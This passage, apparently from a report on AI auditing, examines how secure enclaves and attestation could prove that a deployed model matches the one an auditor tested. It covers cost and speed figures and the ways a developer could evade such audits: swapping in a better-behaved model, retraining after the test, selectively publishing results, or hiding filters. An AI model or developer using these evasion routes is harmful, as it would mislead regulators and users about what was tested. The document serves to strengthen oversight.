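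The Proof of Cloud Alliance relies less on any single host because several independent organisations jointly keep a signed register of where each chip is. Sakurai reports that to add a machine, members may witness it in person, fit tamper-evident radio tags and then hold a majority vote. This costs much more than signing a certificate, which Sakurai presents as a drawback, but the cost of sending someone to look at the machine seems acceptable for an occasional high-stakes audit.

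The methods of nuclear inspectors could also help. Somebody has to open the computer to place a device between its processor and memory, so the developer and the auditor could each seal the case and point a camera at it, though Johnston's results suggest that they should not rely on the seals alone. The auditor could also pick the machine at random from a large registered group just before the test. A developer that had extracted the key from one machine in advance could then pass off a false enclave only if the auditor picked that machine.

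### Is this the model that people use?

Even if the enclave worked perfectly, AVERI would know only that the weights Google supplied had produced the answers. Customers use Gemini through Google's ordinary service, and Trask and colleagues describe no step that compares the weights running there with those in the enclave. A developer could submit a better-behaved model for the test, or retrain the deployed model a week later, without breaking the seal on the tested weights.

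In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that the auditor and the developer each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and produces a single overall result. The enclave then issues an attestation that ties this result to a hash of the model and a hash of the test, and publishes it in a public log.

To deploy the model, the developer loads it into another enclave. Software in the enclave hashes the weights, compares the hash with the one in the log, and shuts down if they differ. A user checks this enclave's attestation before sending a question. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model and the test result. If the answer is harmful, the user can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use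 the same method after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

The prototype, built on Amazon's cloud, ran a small public model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 prompts from each of three tests. The enclave could use only an ordinary processor and limited memory, so the model had to be compressed by storing its weights less precisely. The table compares the compressed model inside the enclave with the same model outside an enclave and with the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

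| | Compressed model, in enclave | Compressed model, no enclave | Uncompressed model, graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics chip. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

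These figures are out of date, because most of the overhead came from running without a graphics chip. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight graphics chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company sells the enclave service, so it has an interest in the result. The enclave slowed the model by about 7 per cent in normal use. The slowdown rose to 33 per cent when the auditors recorded the model's internal activity, because the recording method made the processor send many more separate instructions to the graphics chips over an encrypted link. The slowdown in normal use is probably small enough for a developer to serve its customers from enclaves, although the largest models need many connected machines, which Trask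 and colleagues have not yet tried.

#### What the matching hash leaves open

Compression makes it harder to claim that the tested and deployed models match. Schnabl and colleagues allow a developer to audit a compressed model and deploy the original, with an attestation that the compressed model came from the original. The two models' scores differed by 7.5 percentage points on the knowledge questions, though Schnabl and colleagues call the audit a valid approximation. The gap in toxic answers was only one in 500, which is reassuring for this model, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. The auditor should insist on testing the full model if the enclave has enough memory for it.

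The design also relies on the maker of the enclave, which in the prototype was Amazon, which also hosted it. Running the test on several makers' enclaves would let users choose whose attestation to trust, but each enclave would need a copy of the weights and prompts, and a flaw in any one could leak both.

A developer might also run many audits and publish only the good results. Imamura, whose design similarly uses a hash to link a secret file to its test result, says a certificate shows the result of one audit but doesn't rule out failures in others. Imamura proposes that users specify which audits they require. Keeping the prompts secret also helps, because the developer cannot run the test without the auditor, who can count the attempts.

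Identical weights can also behave differently in use, because developers often add hidden instructions and filters that block certain questions or answers. A model might refuse to discuss explosives in the test only because of instructions that a business customer can replace. The attestation would have to cover the instructions and filters too, and each change to them would require a new test or an argument that the old one still applies.

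Until developers serve their models from enclaves, an auditor can at least roughly compare the model in the enclave with the public service. It could send both the same 500 ordinary questions, using ones it does not mind revealing. If one refused 10 per cent and the other 20 per cent, the difference would be far too large to be chance, and the developer would have to explain it, perhaps by pointing to a filter on the public service. A difference between 10 and 12 per cent could easily be chance, so this check would catch a crude substitution but probably not a careful one.
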